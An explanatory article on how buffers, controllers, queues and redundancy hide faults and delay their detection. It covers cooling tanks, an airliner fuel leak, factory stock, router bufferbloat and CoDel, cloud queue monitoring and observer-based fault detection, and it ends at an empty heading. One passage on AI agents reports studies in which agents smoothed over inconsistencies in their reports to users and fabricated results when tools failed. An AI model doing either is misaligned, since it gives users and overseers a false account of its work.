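# How buffering in automated systems delays failure detection, and monitoring designs for earlier discovery

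## Buffers, hidden faults and detection delay

Automated systems often keep producing normal output after something inside them has broken. Factories hold stock between machines, computing services keep spare servers and repeat failed requests, flight controls push harder against a disturbance, and people find workarounds. Engineers build in most of this capacity because without it small faults would stop the whole system. But it also delays discovery, because people watching the output have no reason to look further while it looks right. Work on the problem comes from control engineering, dependable computing, aviation safety and, most recently, the study of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools).

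### A leaking tank

For example, a machine's cooling water may circulate through a tank, so the tank loses no water in normal running. If the level drops, a float valve opens and lets in water from a supply drum until the level is restored. If a seam starts to leak, the valve opens a little more often and the drum slowly empties, but the reading on the tank's level gauge, the only instrument anyone checks, stays the same.

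The drum and its valve form a *buffer*, which is anything that lets a system keep its output normal for a time after something has gone wrong. The *reserve*, or slack, is how much the buffer can still absorb before the output suffers, here the water left in the drum. *Compensation* is the activity that offsets the fault, here the topping-up. *Masking* is the effect of that activity on an observer, who sees a normal level despite the leak. The leak is a *hidden fault*, or latent fault, until it changes something that the monitors measure. *Visible failure* begins when users or monitors can detect that the output is wrong or missing, here when the drum runs dry and the level falls. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the fault until the person or system responsible for repair detects it or is told of it. This delay can end before visible failure, if somebody happens to look into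 the drum, or after it, if the level falls on a Sunday and the fitter hears about it on Monday.

A hidden fault in this sense can already be active. In the standard vocabulary of computing, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a fault is dormant until it causes an error, an error is a wrong internal state that may lead to failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service. By these definitions, the leak is active from its first minute because it has already produced an error, the missing water in the drum, though it has not yet caused a failure.

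An automatic refill valve can hide a leak in a swimming pool by replacing the lost water. The City of Mesa, Arizona, tells owners in a 2022 leaflet that up to 30% of pools may leak, and that leaks often go unnoticed because half of all pools have such a valve. To test for a leak, the owner turns off the valve, stands a bucket of water on the pool's top step, filled to the level of the pool, and compares the two levels after a few days. Evaporation lowers both, so a larger drop in the pool indicates a leak. In *Pools and Outdoor Water Features* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends a separate water meter for the pool, which shows a leak as extra inflow even while the valve keeps the level steady.

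### How long a reserve hides a fault

In the simplest model, a fault drains a reserve of size S at a constant rate d, so the reserve hides the fault for a time S/d.

Suppose the drum holds 1,200 litres and the seam leaks 10 litres an hour. The level stays normal for 120 hours. Suppose also that a repair takes 48 hours, mostly waiting for a part, and that a safety switch stops the machine as soon as the level drops. If the fitter learns of the leak at once, the repair is finished with 72 hours to spare. If nobody learns of it until the level drops, the machine stands still for 48 hours.

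Now double the drum.

| | 1,200-litre reserve | 2,400-litre reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Time the leak stays hidden from the level gauge | 120 h | 240 h |
| Margin after repair, leak known at once | 72 h | 192 h |
| Margin after repair, leak found within 24 h by a daily meter reading | at least 48 h | at least 168 h |
| Machine stopped, leak found when the level drops | 48 h | 48 h |

Doubling the reserve doubles the time available for repair, but also the time before anyone knows a repair is needed. If the owner watches only the level, the stoppage comes later with the larger drum but lasts just as long, and another 1,200 litres have to be kept on the floor. An alarm on the drum makes the extra reserve useful. If it sounds when the drum is a quarter full, it leaves 30 hours with the small drum, which is too little for the repair, and 60 hours with the large one, which is enough.

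Real faults rarely drain a reserve at a constant rate. If something refills the reserve at a rate r while the fault drains it at a rate d, the hiding time becomes S/(d − r), and if r is at least as large as d, the fault never shows. This is why a leak in the pool on mains water can run for years. A leak may also widen. If it starts from nothing and grows by g litres an hour every hour, the total loss after time t is gt²/2, so the reserve lasts √(2S/g). With g at 0.5, the small drum hides the leak for about 69 hours and the large one for about 98. Doubling the reserve hides the leak for only 41% longer, and the leak is 41% bigger when it is found, at 49 litres an hour instead of 35.

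An accident on 24 August 2001 gives a rough check on the arithmetic. A fuel line cracked on the right engine of an Air Transat Airbus A330 carrying 306 people over the Atlantic. The minute-by-minute figures come from GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the final report of Portugal's air accident investigators. The leak began at 04:38. At 05:11 the aircraft's fuel system began moving the last 3.2 tonnes of fuel forward from a tank in the tail, as it does on every flight, though normally much later. FAA's *Airbus A330-243*, published by the US aviation regulator, explains that the system sent more of this fuel to the leaking side because it also keeps the two wings in balance. The transfer delayed the crew's first fuel alert, which depended on a three-tonne difference between the wings.

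During the transfer, the leak grew from 9.7 to 13.2 tonnes an hour. At those rates, 3.2 tonnes would hide the leak for 15 to 20 minutes. GPIAA put the actual delay at about 15 minutes.

The alert came at 05:33, 55 minutes after the leak began. The transfer from the tail tank lasted 19 minutes, so it explains only part of the detection delay. The leak had also started small. The one scheduled fuel check in that period, at 04:58, showed the quantity within 1% of plan, and odd oil readings then took up the crew's attention. The aircraft displayed a green memo throughout the transfer, but this was not enough to reveal the leak, because pilots see that memo routinely and this crew did not register how long it stayed on. By the time of the alert, the aircraft had lost 6.65 tonnes of fuel. Both engines later stopped for lack of fuel, and the captain glided the aircraft to a landing in the Azores.

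A buffer usually helps with a lasting fault only if someone knows of the fault while the buffer is absorbing it. A fault that clears up by itself, such as a momentary loss of connection, needs no repair, so the buffer only has to outlast it. Scheduled maintenance can also replace a leaking seam before the drum is empty, even if no one knew about the leak. But if an undetected fault persists or grows and no maintenance is due, the buffer only postpones the failure. Avižienis and colleagues give the same warning about fault-tolerant computers, where masking can "conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". They add that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection.

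### Four kinds of buffer

Buffers differ in what they do to the signal of a fault, and so in where an observer would have to look for it.

Queues and stocks delay the signs of a failure. When a machine stops, the next one in line keeps working through the parts that have piled up between them, so the stoppage reaches the end of the line late but otherwise unchanged. Counting those parts would reveal the stoppage earlier, because the pile shrinks while the first machine is down.

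A controller, meaning a device that measures a quantity and acts to keep it on target, cancels the signal instead. Float valves and autopilots are both controllers. In 2021, an autopilot held a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 steady while the thrust of its two engines became increasingly unequal, before the aircraft crashed. The disturbance disappears from the controlled quantity and appears in the controller's effort, such as the inflow through a valve or the deflection of a control surface. This can go on until *saturation*, when the mechanism reaches its limit and can offset no more.

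Redundancy, retries and fallbacks replace the part or the attempt that failed. A spare disk takes over, a program sends its request again, or a *fallback* (a second way of producing the result) steps in automatically. The user still gets a correct answer, and the evidence of the fault is in the number of spares left or attempts made. Replacement requires detecting that the original has failed, which is hard in a gray failure, where a component works badly but still passes its health checks. *MeshHeal* (2026) reports measurements from a network of AI agents in which some were running on degraded models. The repair mechanism under test stopped giving ordinary work to one degraded agent after 8.0 tasks on average and to another after 12.4. None of the rival methods ever fully isolated the degraded agents, so their detection delay counts as infinite. Yet after the first degradation, one of those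 rivals, Symphony, answered 80.6% of tasks correctly, against 81.2% for the network that did isolate them, so comparing answers alone would have given little evidence of the difference.

The fourth kind is improvisation, by people and now by AI agents. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report interviews about it with airline pilots and training departments. Crews completed flights despite clumsy cockpit automation by using private tricks, recipes and rules about which functions to leave alone. Woods and Sarter concluded that the design faults had so few bad consequences because the pilots were good at their jobs. Accident statistics are therefore a poor way to find those faults. Workarounds are also harder to monitor than a drum's level or the number of retries, because they leave a trace only if the person who invented them mentions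 them.

AI agents improvise too, with mixed results. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents that found a tool missing recovered in 39.9% of trials. More relevant to detection, when a fault produced no error message, agents missed it in 41% of trials. Sometimes they noticed an inconsistency but smoothed it over in their report to the user. An agent can also resort to *fabrication*, stating as fact a result that its tools did not supply, so the output looks normal even though the real result is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) has evidence that this happens mostly in runs with little or no retrying.

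A system can have more than one kind of buffer. The cooling tank has two, a drum that holds a reserve and a valve that offsets disturbances. A fitter who refilled the drum every Friday without reporting it would be a third.

### Where the idea comes from

W. Ross Ashby observed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that good regulation hides information about disturbances. In his example, reprinted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 7* (2019), a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Selection 8* (2019) includes Ashby's general statement that a good regulator "blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to essential variables", which are the variables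 that must stay within bounds.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* expresses the principle quantitatively as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V is variety, the number of distinguishable states on a logarithmic scale; E is the essential variables, D the disturbances and R the regulator's possible responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. With eight possible disturbances (3 bits), four distinct responses (2 bits) and 1 bit of passive buffering, the minimum variety in E is zero. A perfect regulator would reach that minimum, and an observer who saw only E could not tell which of the eight disturbances had occurred, or whether any had. Ashby counted this as successful regulation, but it becomes a problem when the disturbance is a fault that needs repair.

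Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, that automatic control can "camouflage" a system failure by working against the changes in the variables, so that trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control. The harm goes beyond lost time because the operator who must then take over is poorly prepared. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in when the controller can no longer compensate has no time to do this, and faces an unusual situation with skills that have faded from disuse.

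Bainbridge drew two recommendations from this: the automatic equipment should itself monitor the variables for unusual movement, and "automatic systems should fail obviously". Taken literally, the second would rule out most buffers. Bainbridge knew its limits, since an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised and nobody can simply shut it down. The two recommendations fit together better if the system has to make the loss of reserve obvious. It can then keep its output steady as long as it also shows how much effort that takes.

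Woods and Sarter contrasted cockpit automation with a good human partner. A pilot struggling to keep the wings level in icing would mention it, or the other pilot would notice the effort and ask. The automation compensated silently until it neared its limits, so crews took over late and unprepared. They thought a simple alarm was not enough, because designers tend to set the threshold too early or too late. They also thought a sound that played whenever the automation was active would soon become background noise.

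This course of events is called decompensation. Physicians use the term when, for example, a weakened heart can no longer compensate by working harder. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, a chapter with cases from urban firefighting and crisis management, Woods and Branlat apply it to systems in general, as one of three patterns of failure. They say a system decompensates when it exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. In the first phase, compensation keeps up with a growing disturbance and performance looks fine. In the second, it can no longer keep up, and performance collapses.

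In a cascade, a second fault draws on whatever the first has left in the buffer. Suppose another seam in the cooling tank opens 60 hours after the first and also leaks 10 litres an hour. The fitter spots this leak immediately, assumes the drum is full, and expects to have 120 hours for a 48-hour repair. But the drum is already half empty and draining twice as fast as the fitter assumes, so it will be dry in 30 hours.

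## Queues and stocks that delay the signal of a fault

If a machine starts making bad parts, they join the back of the stock waiting for the next machine, and an inspector at the other end keeps receiving good parts until the older ones run out. Packets in an internet router and jobs in a cloud service wait in the same way. In each case, the delay depends mainly on how many items are waiting and how fast they leave.

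### Little's law and the wait for inspection

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ the average number that arrive per unit of time, and W the average time an item spends there. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in process. A wafer therefore spends an average of 45 days there, and a fault at the first step could continue for about that long before a test at the end of the line revealed it.

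*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves the law for a system that is empty at the start and end of a period T. If N items arrive in that period and A is the area under a plot of the number of items in the system over time, the average number of items is A/T. Each item adds to the area for as long as it is in the system, so A is also the total wait of all the items, and the average wait is A/N. The arrival rate is N/T, and N/T × A/N = A/T, so the average number of items equals the arrival rate times the average wait. The proof does not depend on the order in which items leave.

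The order in which an inspector takes parts from a queue strongly affects how soon a fault is found. Suppose 600 good parts are waiting when a machine goes wrong, and the inspector takes 100 an hour, oldest first. The inspector reaches the first bad part after six hours. If the machine also makes 100 parts an hour, it has made another 600 by then, and all of them are suspect. An inspector who took the newest part first would find a bad one almost at once, but the 600 older parts would stay in the queue.

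If the inspector takes μ parts an hour, oldest first, and n parts are ahead of the first bad one, the delay is at least n/μ hours. It is longer if the inspector measures only a sample. *Integrated Analysis of Quality and Production Logistics Performance in Asynchronous Manufacturing Lines* (Colledani, 2008) models lines with control charts, which raise an alarm when the measurements of a sample fall outside set limits. If the inspector measures m parts, lets the next h pass, and needs k samples on average to notice the fault, sampling adds k(h + m)/μ hours. With 5 parts measured, 30 let through and two samples needed, sampling adds 70 parts, or 42 minutes at 100 parts an hour. The stock of 600 adds more than eight times as much, so more frequent sampling would shorten the delay on this line only slightly.

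### When more stock means fewer good parts

A larger stock between machines usually raises total output, because a breakdown is less likely to stop the rest of the line. It can also raise the number of bad parts. Kim and Gershwin (2005) model this trade-off in *Integrated quality and quantity modeling of a production line*.

In this model, a machine is in one of three states: making good parts, making bad parts without anyone knowing, or stopped. It goes from good to bad at a rate g and leaves the bad state at a rate f, when someone detects the defects or the machine breaks down. Over a long period it must enter the bad state as often as it leaves, so g × P(good) = f × P(bad), where P is the share of time in each state. The yield, or the share of parts that are good, is therefore f/(f + g).

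Suppose the machine in the example above runs for 100 hours on average before it goes bad, and the inspector recognises the first bad part that arrives. With 600 parts waiting, each bad phase lasts 6 hours and the yield is 100/106, or 94.3%. With 1,200 waiting, each bad phase lasts 12 hours and the yield falls to 100/112, or 89.3%. The larger stock would have to raise total output by 5.7% to keep the number of good parts the same.

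This arithmetic applies to faults that persist, such as a broken tool that spoils every part until someone replaces it. Early detection matters much less for defects that are independent of each other, such as those caused by occasional flaws in the raw material, because stopping the machine does not prevent the next one.

Kim and Gershwin studied a line of two machines in which the first can go bad but only the second has an inspector. A larger buffer raised the output of good parts in some cases and lowered it in others. According to Kim (2005), *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, the thesis behind the paper, a larger buffer does harm when the first machine goes bad often and has little or no inspection of its own, while the second machine's inspection is reliable and leads to repair of the first. The first machine must also be the faster of the two when each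 runs alone.

How much a larger buffer delays detection depends partly on the speed of the first machine. Gershwin (2007), in *Quality and Quantity*, a set of lecture slides, explains that a faster first machine keeps the buffer close to full, whatever its size. When the inspector finds the first bad part, every part behind it in the buffer is also bad, so a larger buffer holds more bad parts. A slower first machine leaves the buffer nearly empty most of the time, so extra space adds little delay and is still useful during a breakdown.

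Cases between these have a best buffer size. In Kim's example, good output stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 parts per unit of time for every size from 0 to 50, so even a badly chosen size reduced it by less than a tenth. In the harmful case, the yield fell steeply as the buffer grew.

Kim compared the model with computer simulations of 50 lines, and its estimates of good output were off by 0.46% on average. This tested the model's mathematical approximations, not whether real machines behave this way. Gershwin calls the three-state machine "much too simple" because any repair in the model also fixes the quality fault, even if the repair only replaces a burnt-out motor. Still, Colledani's more detailed model also has a best buffer size in some cases. In that model, speeding up the first machine increased good output when the buffer was small and reduced it when the buffer was large.

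Advocates of lean manufacturing reduce stock partly to reveal faults sooner. Less stock does shorten the delay, but the harmful case is the only one in which it always increases the number of good parts. Moving the inspection stations is often better, because it shortens the delay without sacrificing protection against breakdowns. Gershwin reports simulations of all 16,384 possible arrangements of inspection stations on a line with 15 machines and 14 buffers. Three well-placed stations gave more good parts than seven badly placed ones, and eight in the best places did almost as well as fifteen.

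### A buffer that holds suspect parts back

A buffer can also make late detection cheaper. *Measuring the Impact of a Delay Buffer on Quality Costs* (Moinzadeh and Klastorin, 1995) models a process that makes no defective items until it shifts out of control, after which each item is defective with probability α. An inspector tests the last m of every n items. A "delay buffer" directly after the process holds items before they move on to other machines or to customers. When a test finds a defect, the operators stop the whole line, repair the machine and examine every untested item in the buffer. In the paper's calculations, the buffer could significantly reduce the expected total cost, because fewer defects got through to cause rework and warranty claims.

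As an invented example of how large such a buffer needs to be, suppose the inspector tests the last 5 of every 100 parts, and 30% of parts are defective after a shift. The chance that a sample of five contains at least one defect is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A buffer of 100 parts therefore still holds every suspect part in at least 83% of cases. This rises to 97% with 200 parts and 99.5% with 300, so a buffer larger than that adds little.

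Whether a buffer helps or harms depends largely on whether parts are inspected before or after it. In Kim and Gershwin's model, inspection comes after the buffer, so every stored part adds to the detection delay. In Moinzadeh and Klastorin's model, parts are inspected as they leave the machine, so the buffer delays their delivery but not the detection of a fault. The models also use different measures of performance. Kim and Gershwin count good parts, and holding back a bad part does not increase that count. Moinzadeh and Klastorin count the cost of defects that escape, and holding parts back can prevent those escapes.

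In the example with 600 parts waiting, a test station at the machine's exit would cut the detection delay from six hours to about an hour or less, even if it tested only five parts in every hundred. The 600 parts could stay in place as a holding buffer. However, every part would still reach the customer six hours later than it would without the buffer, and someone would have to sort the suspect parts after each alarm.

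### Packet loss as a late signal

On a data network, the delayed evidence is a missing item rather than a defective one. The queues in routers along the way are hidden from a computer that sends a file over the internet, so it relies on TCP, the protocol that governs most such transfers, to find a suitable speed by trial. According to UC Santa Barbara lecture notes, TCP enlarges its window, the amount of data it allows in transit at once, until a packet gets lost. It takes the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window.

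TCP senders slow down when a packet is lost. This works well with small buffers, because a router with too much traffic soon runs out of space and drops a packet. But according to a case study in *Communications of the ACM*, as memory became cheap, manufacturers added more and more of it to prevent any packet loss, which disabled the signal that TCP depends on. Gettys and Nichols, in *Bufferbloat* (2011), use that term for buffers inside the network that are too large and often full.

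As in the factory, the delay is the amount stored divided by the rate at which it drains. A buffer with room for 830 packets of 1,500 bytes holds about 10 megabits. A link that carries 100 megabits a second empties it in a tenth of a second, but if the link is wireless and a weak signal cuts it to 1 megabit a second, that takes ten seconds. A buffer that was a reasonable size when installed can therefore become far too large even if nobody changes the equipment.

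An oversized router buffer delays the warning of congestion in two ways. The router drops nothing until the buffer is full, and the receiver detects a missing packet only when later packets have passed through the whole queue. Until the sender learns of the loss, it keeps speeding up. Researchers at the University of Cambridge report that when this delay reaches several seconds, it causes recurring bursts of severe congestion, which appear in network records as waves of repeated packets every few tens of seconds.

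Briscoe (2019), in *Rapid Signalling of Queue Dynamics*, points out that late congestion signals make a queue overshoot and undershoot. In a simplified case, a sender exceeds a link's capacity and keeps increasing its rate by 1 megabit per second every second. If the warning takes 0.1 seconds, 0.005 megabits of excess data pile up. If it takes 3 seconds, the excess is 4.5 megabits, which is 900 times as much for a delay 30 times as long. The undershoot occurs because the sender keeps slowing down in response to a queue that has already drained, which leaves part of the link idle.

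### How CoDel finds a standing queue

Routers need buffers to hold bursts of traffic, so removing the buffers would not solve the problem. A router has to distinguish useful queues from useless ones. *Controlling Queue Delay* (Nichols and Jacobson, 2012) illustrates the difference with a connection that has room for 20 packets in transit. A sender with a window of 25 packets first releases them in a burst, and a long queue forms at the slowest link. Most of the queue clears within one round trip (the time for a packet to reach the receiver and for the acknowledgement to come back). After that, the sender releases one packet for each one that arrives, so a queue of five packets remains for the rest of the transfer. This remaining queue delays every packet without increasing throughput.

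Nichols and Jacobson used the shortest wait in the recent past to distinguish a standing queue from a harmless burst. This wait drops soon after a burst, when some packet gets through with little delay, but stays high in a standing queue because every packet is delayed. Queue length is not a reliable measure, since the harmless burst makes the longer queue. The time for which the buffer is occupied is not reliable either, because a series of healthy bursts can keep it occupied all the time.

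Their algorithm, CoDel (short for "controlled delay"), uses this as follows:

1. When a packet arrives, the router stamps it with the time.
2. When the packet leaves, the router subtracts the stamp from the current time to get the packet's wait.
3. If the wait is below 5 milliseconds, the *target*, CoDel takes no action and starts its count afresh. It does the same if the buffer holds less than one full-sized packet.
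4. If the wait stays above the target for 100 milliseconds, the *interval*, then even the luckiest packet in that time waited too long. CoDel drops one packet, which signals the sender to slow down.
5. While the waits remain too long, CoDel drops further packets at ever shorter gaps, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number dropped. If the first gap is 100 milliseconds, the next ones are 71, 58 and 50.
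6. When a wait falls below the target, CoDel stops dropping. If the trouble returns soon afterwards, it resumes at about the rate it had reached.

CoDel therefore needs to store only how long the wait has been above the target, not a list of past waits. Because it measures time instead of packets, it needs no adjustment when the link speed changes. Five full-sized packets cause a harmless wait of 0.6 milliseconds at 100 megabits a second, but a problematic wait of 60 milliseconds at 1 megabit a second.

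Nichols and Jacobson chose the target and the interval by experiment. With a target below 5 milliseconds, some links were partly idle, while a higher target brought little or no gain. The interval has to be long enough for a sender to react, and 100 milliseconds worked well for round trips from 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

In one of several thousand simulations, all run with the same constants, the speed of a link changed every 50 seconds, from 100 megabits a second to 10, 1, 50, 1 and back to 100. The buffer held 830 packets. When the router dropped packets only if the buffer was full, packets waited up to 10 seconds. With CoDel, the median wait was 2.7 milliseconds, and the wait was under 90 milliseconds for 95% of the time. The total data transferred was almost the same. Cutting the buffer to 10 packets, a suitable size for the slowest speed, reduced throughput by about 75% with either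 method. In this test, a large buffer with a good monitor therefore worked much better than a small buffer.

CoDel has two weaknesses as a monitor. First, it works only where the queue forms, and it may not be possible to install it there. A household that installs it on a home router may see no improvement if packets pile up in the cable modem, a sealed box with a slower connection on the far side. Second, a packet's measured wait is out of date by the time the packet leaves. A packet at the front of a burst has a short wait even though a long queue has formed behind it. Briscoe proposes multiplying the wait by the ratio of the backlog when the packet leaves to the backlog when it arrived. If a packet waited 5 milliseconds while the backlog grew from 3,000 bytes to 30,000, the corrected figure is 50 milliseconds, a better estimate of the wait for a packet arriving now.

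The tests published in 2012 were simulations, and Nichols and Jacobson wrote that the real test would be use on actual networks. *Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method as an internet specification with the status "experimental".

### The age of the oldest message

Cloud services use queues to separate the programs that create work from those that carry it out. A shop's website, for instance, can put each order in a queue as a message and reply to the customer at once, while other programs (the consumers) process the orders. If the consumers fail for a while, the messages wait and no order gets lost.

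The usual measures of health can look normal during such a failure. Suppose the consumers can handle 1,000 messages a minute and the load rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The throughput graph stays flat at 1,000, and there are no errors. But the backlog grows by 100 messages a minute, and after an hour the oldest message is more than five minutes old. An alarm set to go off when the oldest message reaches one minute would have done so after 11 minutes.

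In *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, published in the Amazon Builders' Library, the Amazon engineer David Yanacek explains that the company's teams watch the age of waiting messages because it rises as soon as consumers fall behind or keep failing. The sender's error rate mostly reflects whether the queue accepts messages. Consumer errors exaggerate the trouble, because a message that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Many services also move messages that have failed too often into a separate "dead-letter" queue. Yanacek recommends an alarm on that queue, but not as the only one, since a message arrives there only after using up all its attempts.

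Early detection matters because a backlog takes time to clear. If messages arrive at a rate a and the consumers can handle c, a backlog of B messages takes B/(c − a) to clear. After a one-hour outage, a service with twice the capacity it normally needs catches up in another hour, while one with 20% more than it needs takes five. In Yanacek's example, the load suddenly rises to ten times what the consumers can handle. If an operator takes 30 minutes to understand and stop it, the queue holds 300 minutes of work, so each minute of delay in detection adds ten minutes to the recovery.

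The number of messages in a queue is harder to interpret than their age. Google Cloud notes in its documentation that a backlog of a million may be acceptable for a service that handles a million messages a second. By Little's law, that is a wait of one second, but at one message a second the wait would be more than eleven days. The count is still useful alongside the age. If both are growing, the consumers cannot keep up. If the backlog is small and steady but the oldest message keeps getting older, a few messages are probably stuck, perhaps because they crash every consumer that tries to process them.

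Message age can also cause false alarms. On a service for internet-connected devices, many messages are old because a device is switched off. Yanacek's colleagues therefore record a message's age only at the first delivery attempt, which leaves out devices that are slow to respond. When many customers share a queue, one of them can fill it and make the whole service look late. AWS's documentation for its queue service, *Available CloudWatch metrics for Amazon SQS*, lists a version of the age metric that excludes such customers.

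Some remedies for a backlog make message age understate the delay. Amazon sometimes moves old messages to a side queue so that consumers can process fresh ones first. The age in the main queue then drops although the old work is still waiting, so the side queue needs its own alarm. A consumer that removes messages without processing them properly also keeps the queue short and the message age low, so finding this fault requires checking the results.

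## Controllers that cancel the symptoms of a fault

Unlike a queue, which delays the evidence of a fault, a controller keeps that evidence out of the output until it saturates, meaning that its actuator reaches its limit. The *error* is the gap between the measured quantity and its target. To correct it, the controller drives an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, whose action on the system is the *control input*. The controller responds to the error whatever its cause, so it offsets a leak in the same way as a change in demand.

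### How integral action removes the symptom

Suppose a pump keeps the water in a tank at a set level. Let x be the deviation from that level in centimetres, u the rate at which the pump raises the level, and f the rate at which a leak lowers it, both in centimetres per minute. The level changes at the rate x′ = u − f. The leak grows steadily from zero, with f = 0.01t after t minutes.

The simplest controller runs the pump in proportion to the error, u = −Kx. With K = 1, the level has to be 1 centimetre low before the pump delivers 1 centimetre per minute. The level therefore sinks as the leak grows, and an alarm set at a 1-centimetre deviation sounds after about 101 minutes.

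Engineers often remove this lasting deviation with integral action. A proportional-integral controller also sums all past error and adds a correction proportional to the total, so u = −Kx − k∫x dt. The total remains when the error returns to zero, so the pump can offset a constant leak with the level exactly on target. If the leak is growing, a small error remains, because the pump's output has to rise by 0.01 every minute to keep pace and the integral term rises at k times the error. With k = 0.5, the error settles at 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 centimetres, while u rises with the leak, reaching 1 after about 100 minutes and 2 after about 200.

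If the pump can deliver at most 5, it saturates after 500 minutes. From then on the leak exceeds the pump's output, and τ minutes after saturation the level has dropped by a further 0.005τ² centimetres. The deviation reaches 1 centimetre when 0.005τ² = 0.98, which takes 14 minutes.

| Alarm | Sounds after | Time left before the pump saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Level off by 1 cm, proportional control only | 101 min | 400 min |
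| Level off by 1 cm, with integral action | 514 min | none |
| Level off by 0.1 cm, with integral action | 504 min | none |
| Pump output above 1, with integral action | 100 min | 400 min |

Making the level alarm ten times as sensitive gains ten minutes. Moving the alarm from the level to the pump gains almost seven hours.

A sudden fault disturbs the level only briefly. If a leak of 1 opens all at once, the level dips by 0.64 centimetres within about a minute and a half and is almost back on target after ten minutes. Someone who reads the gauge every quarter of an hour could easily miss the dip.

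### Watching the controller's output

An alarm on the control input needs only a record of the pump's output and some knowledge of what is normal, not a model of the tank. Knowing what is normal is the harder part. If a factory also draws water from the tank at 0 to 3 centimetres per minute, a pump output of 1 is routine. The alarm threshold then has to be above 3, so a leak that grows while the factory is idle stays undetected for 300 minutes instead of 100.

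The threshold must also be below the output at which the pump saturates. If wear reduces the pump's maximum output to 2.5, an alarm set at 3 on the measured output can never sound, however large the leak.

### Comparing the system with a model

Metering the factory's draw, d, makes it possible to separate demand from leakage. The usual tool is a *residual*, the difference between the measured behaviour and a model's prediction given the actual input. The prediction comes from an *observer*, a simulation that runs alongside the real tank, receives the same input and continually corrects itself towards the measured level.

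If x̂ is the simulated level and r = x − x̂ is the residual, the observer follows x̂′ = u − d + Lr, where L sets the strength of the correction. The real level follows x′ = u − d − f. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives r′ = −f − Lr, so the residual settles near −f/L. With L = 0.5, a leak of f = 0.5 gives a residual of about −1, and an alarm set at that size sounds after 52 minutes. Because u and d cancel in the subtraction, the controller's compensation cannot hide the leak from this monitor.

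This holds only if the model is right. Suppose the pump delivers 5% more than the model assumes. At an output of 4, the extra 0.2 cancels a leak of 0.2 in the residual. If the pump delivers 5% less, a tank with no leak appears to leak 0.2. The threshold has to allow for an apparent leak of 0.25 to avoid false alarms at every output up to 5. If a model error partly offsets a real leak, the leak could then reach 0.5 before the alarm sounds. Averaging more readings reduces random noise but not this error, so a small leak that stays small may never be found.

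Esna Ashari and Feron (*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, 2018) tested three kinds of observer on a laboratory helicopter while its feedback controller was running. They applied a sideways force, then put a small weight on one propeller, then a heavy weight on the main arm. All three observers detected all three faults. The unknown-input observer can also ignore chosen disturbances, which helps to identify the fault, but it needs at least as many measured outputs as disturbances to ignore.

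A second experiment reduced the helicopter's two control commands to 95% and 30% of their proper strength. One residual from the simplest observer changed clearly, then returned to normal as the helicopter settled into a new steady state. A monitor that checked only this residual, and only after the helicopter had settled, would have missed a severe fault that other residuals still showed.

The experiment also shows why it matters which signal is used as the "actual input". The observers received the controller's command, not the weaker signal that reached the motors, so the loss appeared as a mismatch. An observer given the weakened signal would have predicted the helicopter's motion correctly and missed the fault. Measuring the actuator's real output still helps find faults elsewhere, and comparing it with the command tests the actuator itself.

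### Adding a small test input

When a controller holds a system steady, several explanations can fit the same data. Suppose the pump receives a command of 2 and the level is constant. The pump may be healthy and offsetting a leak of 2, or it may be worn, delivering half of each command, and offsetting a leak of 1. Observing the system for longer won't show which is true unless something changes.

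Raising the command by 0.2 for one minute can show whether the pump is worn. Without the controller's own reaction, the level would rise by 0.2 centimetres with a healthy pump and by 0.1 with a worn one. If each level reading has a random error of about 0.1 centimetres (one standard deviation), a single test proves little, but the average of 32 tests gives the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. Doubling the test input cuts the number of tests needed to eight but disturbs the level more.

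*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (Noom, Soloviev and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose test inputs automatically. The engineer first lists candidate models, one for the healthy system and one for each possible fault, with the controller included in each. The software gives every model a probability and updates it after each measurement, raising it for models that predicted the measurement well. It then calculates the next few inputs, within a set size limit, that would best distinguish the models that are still plausible. It applies the first of these inputs and repeats the calculation after the next measurement.

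A single demonstration of this method used a simulated system with five nearly identical candidate models. The controller held two outputs near 3 and 5, and the test input could move the reference by no more than 0.05. Reliable diagnosis was impossible without the test input. When it was added, the probability of the correct model was close to 1 after 400 steps, and the outputs stayed near their targets. In 1,000 simulated runs on a system without a controller, the method needed a median of 78 measurements, compared with 119 for a test sequence fixed in advance. It took about 26 milliseconds of computing per measurement, which is fast enough for many machines.

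The method compares only the models on the list. If the real fault is missing, the probability of the closest wrong model can still approach 1. The method also assumes that the engineer knows how noisy the system and its sensors are. Finally, a test input works only if the equipment can respond to it. A pump already at maximum output cannot respond to a higher command, though a lower one might still work if the tank can tolerate the drop in level.

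### Control designed to hide faults

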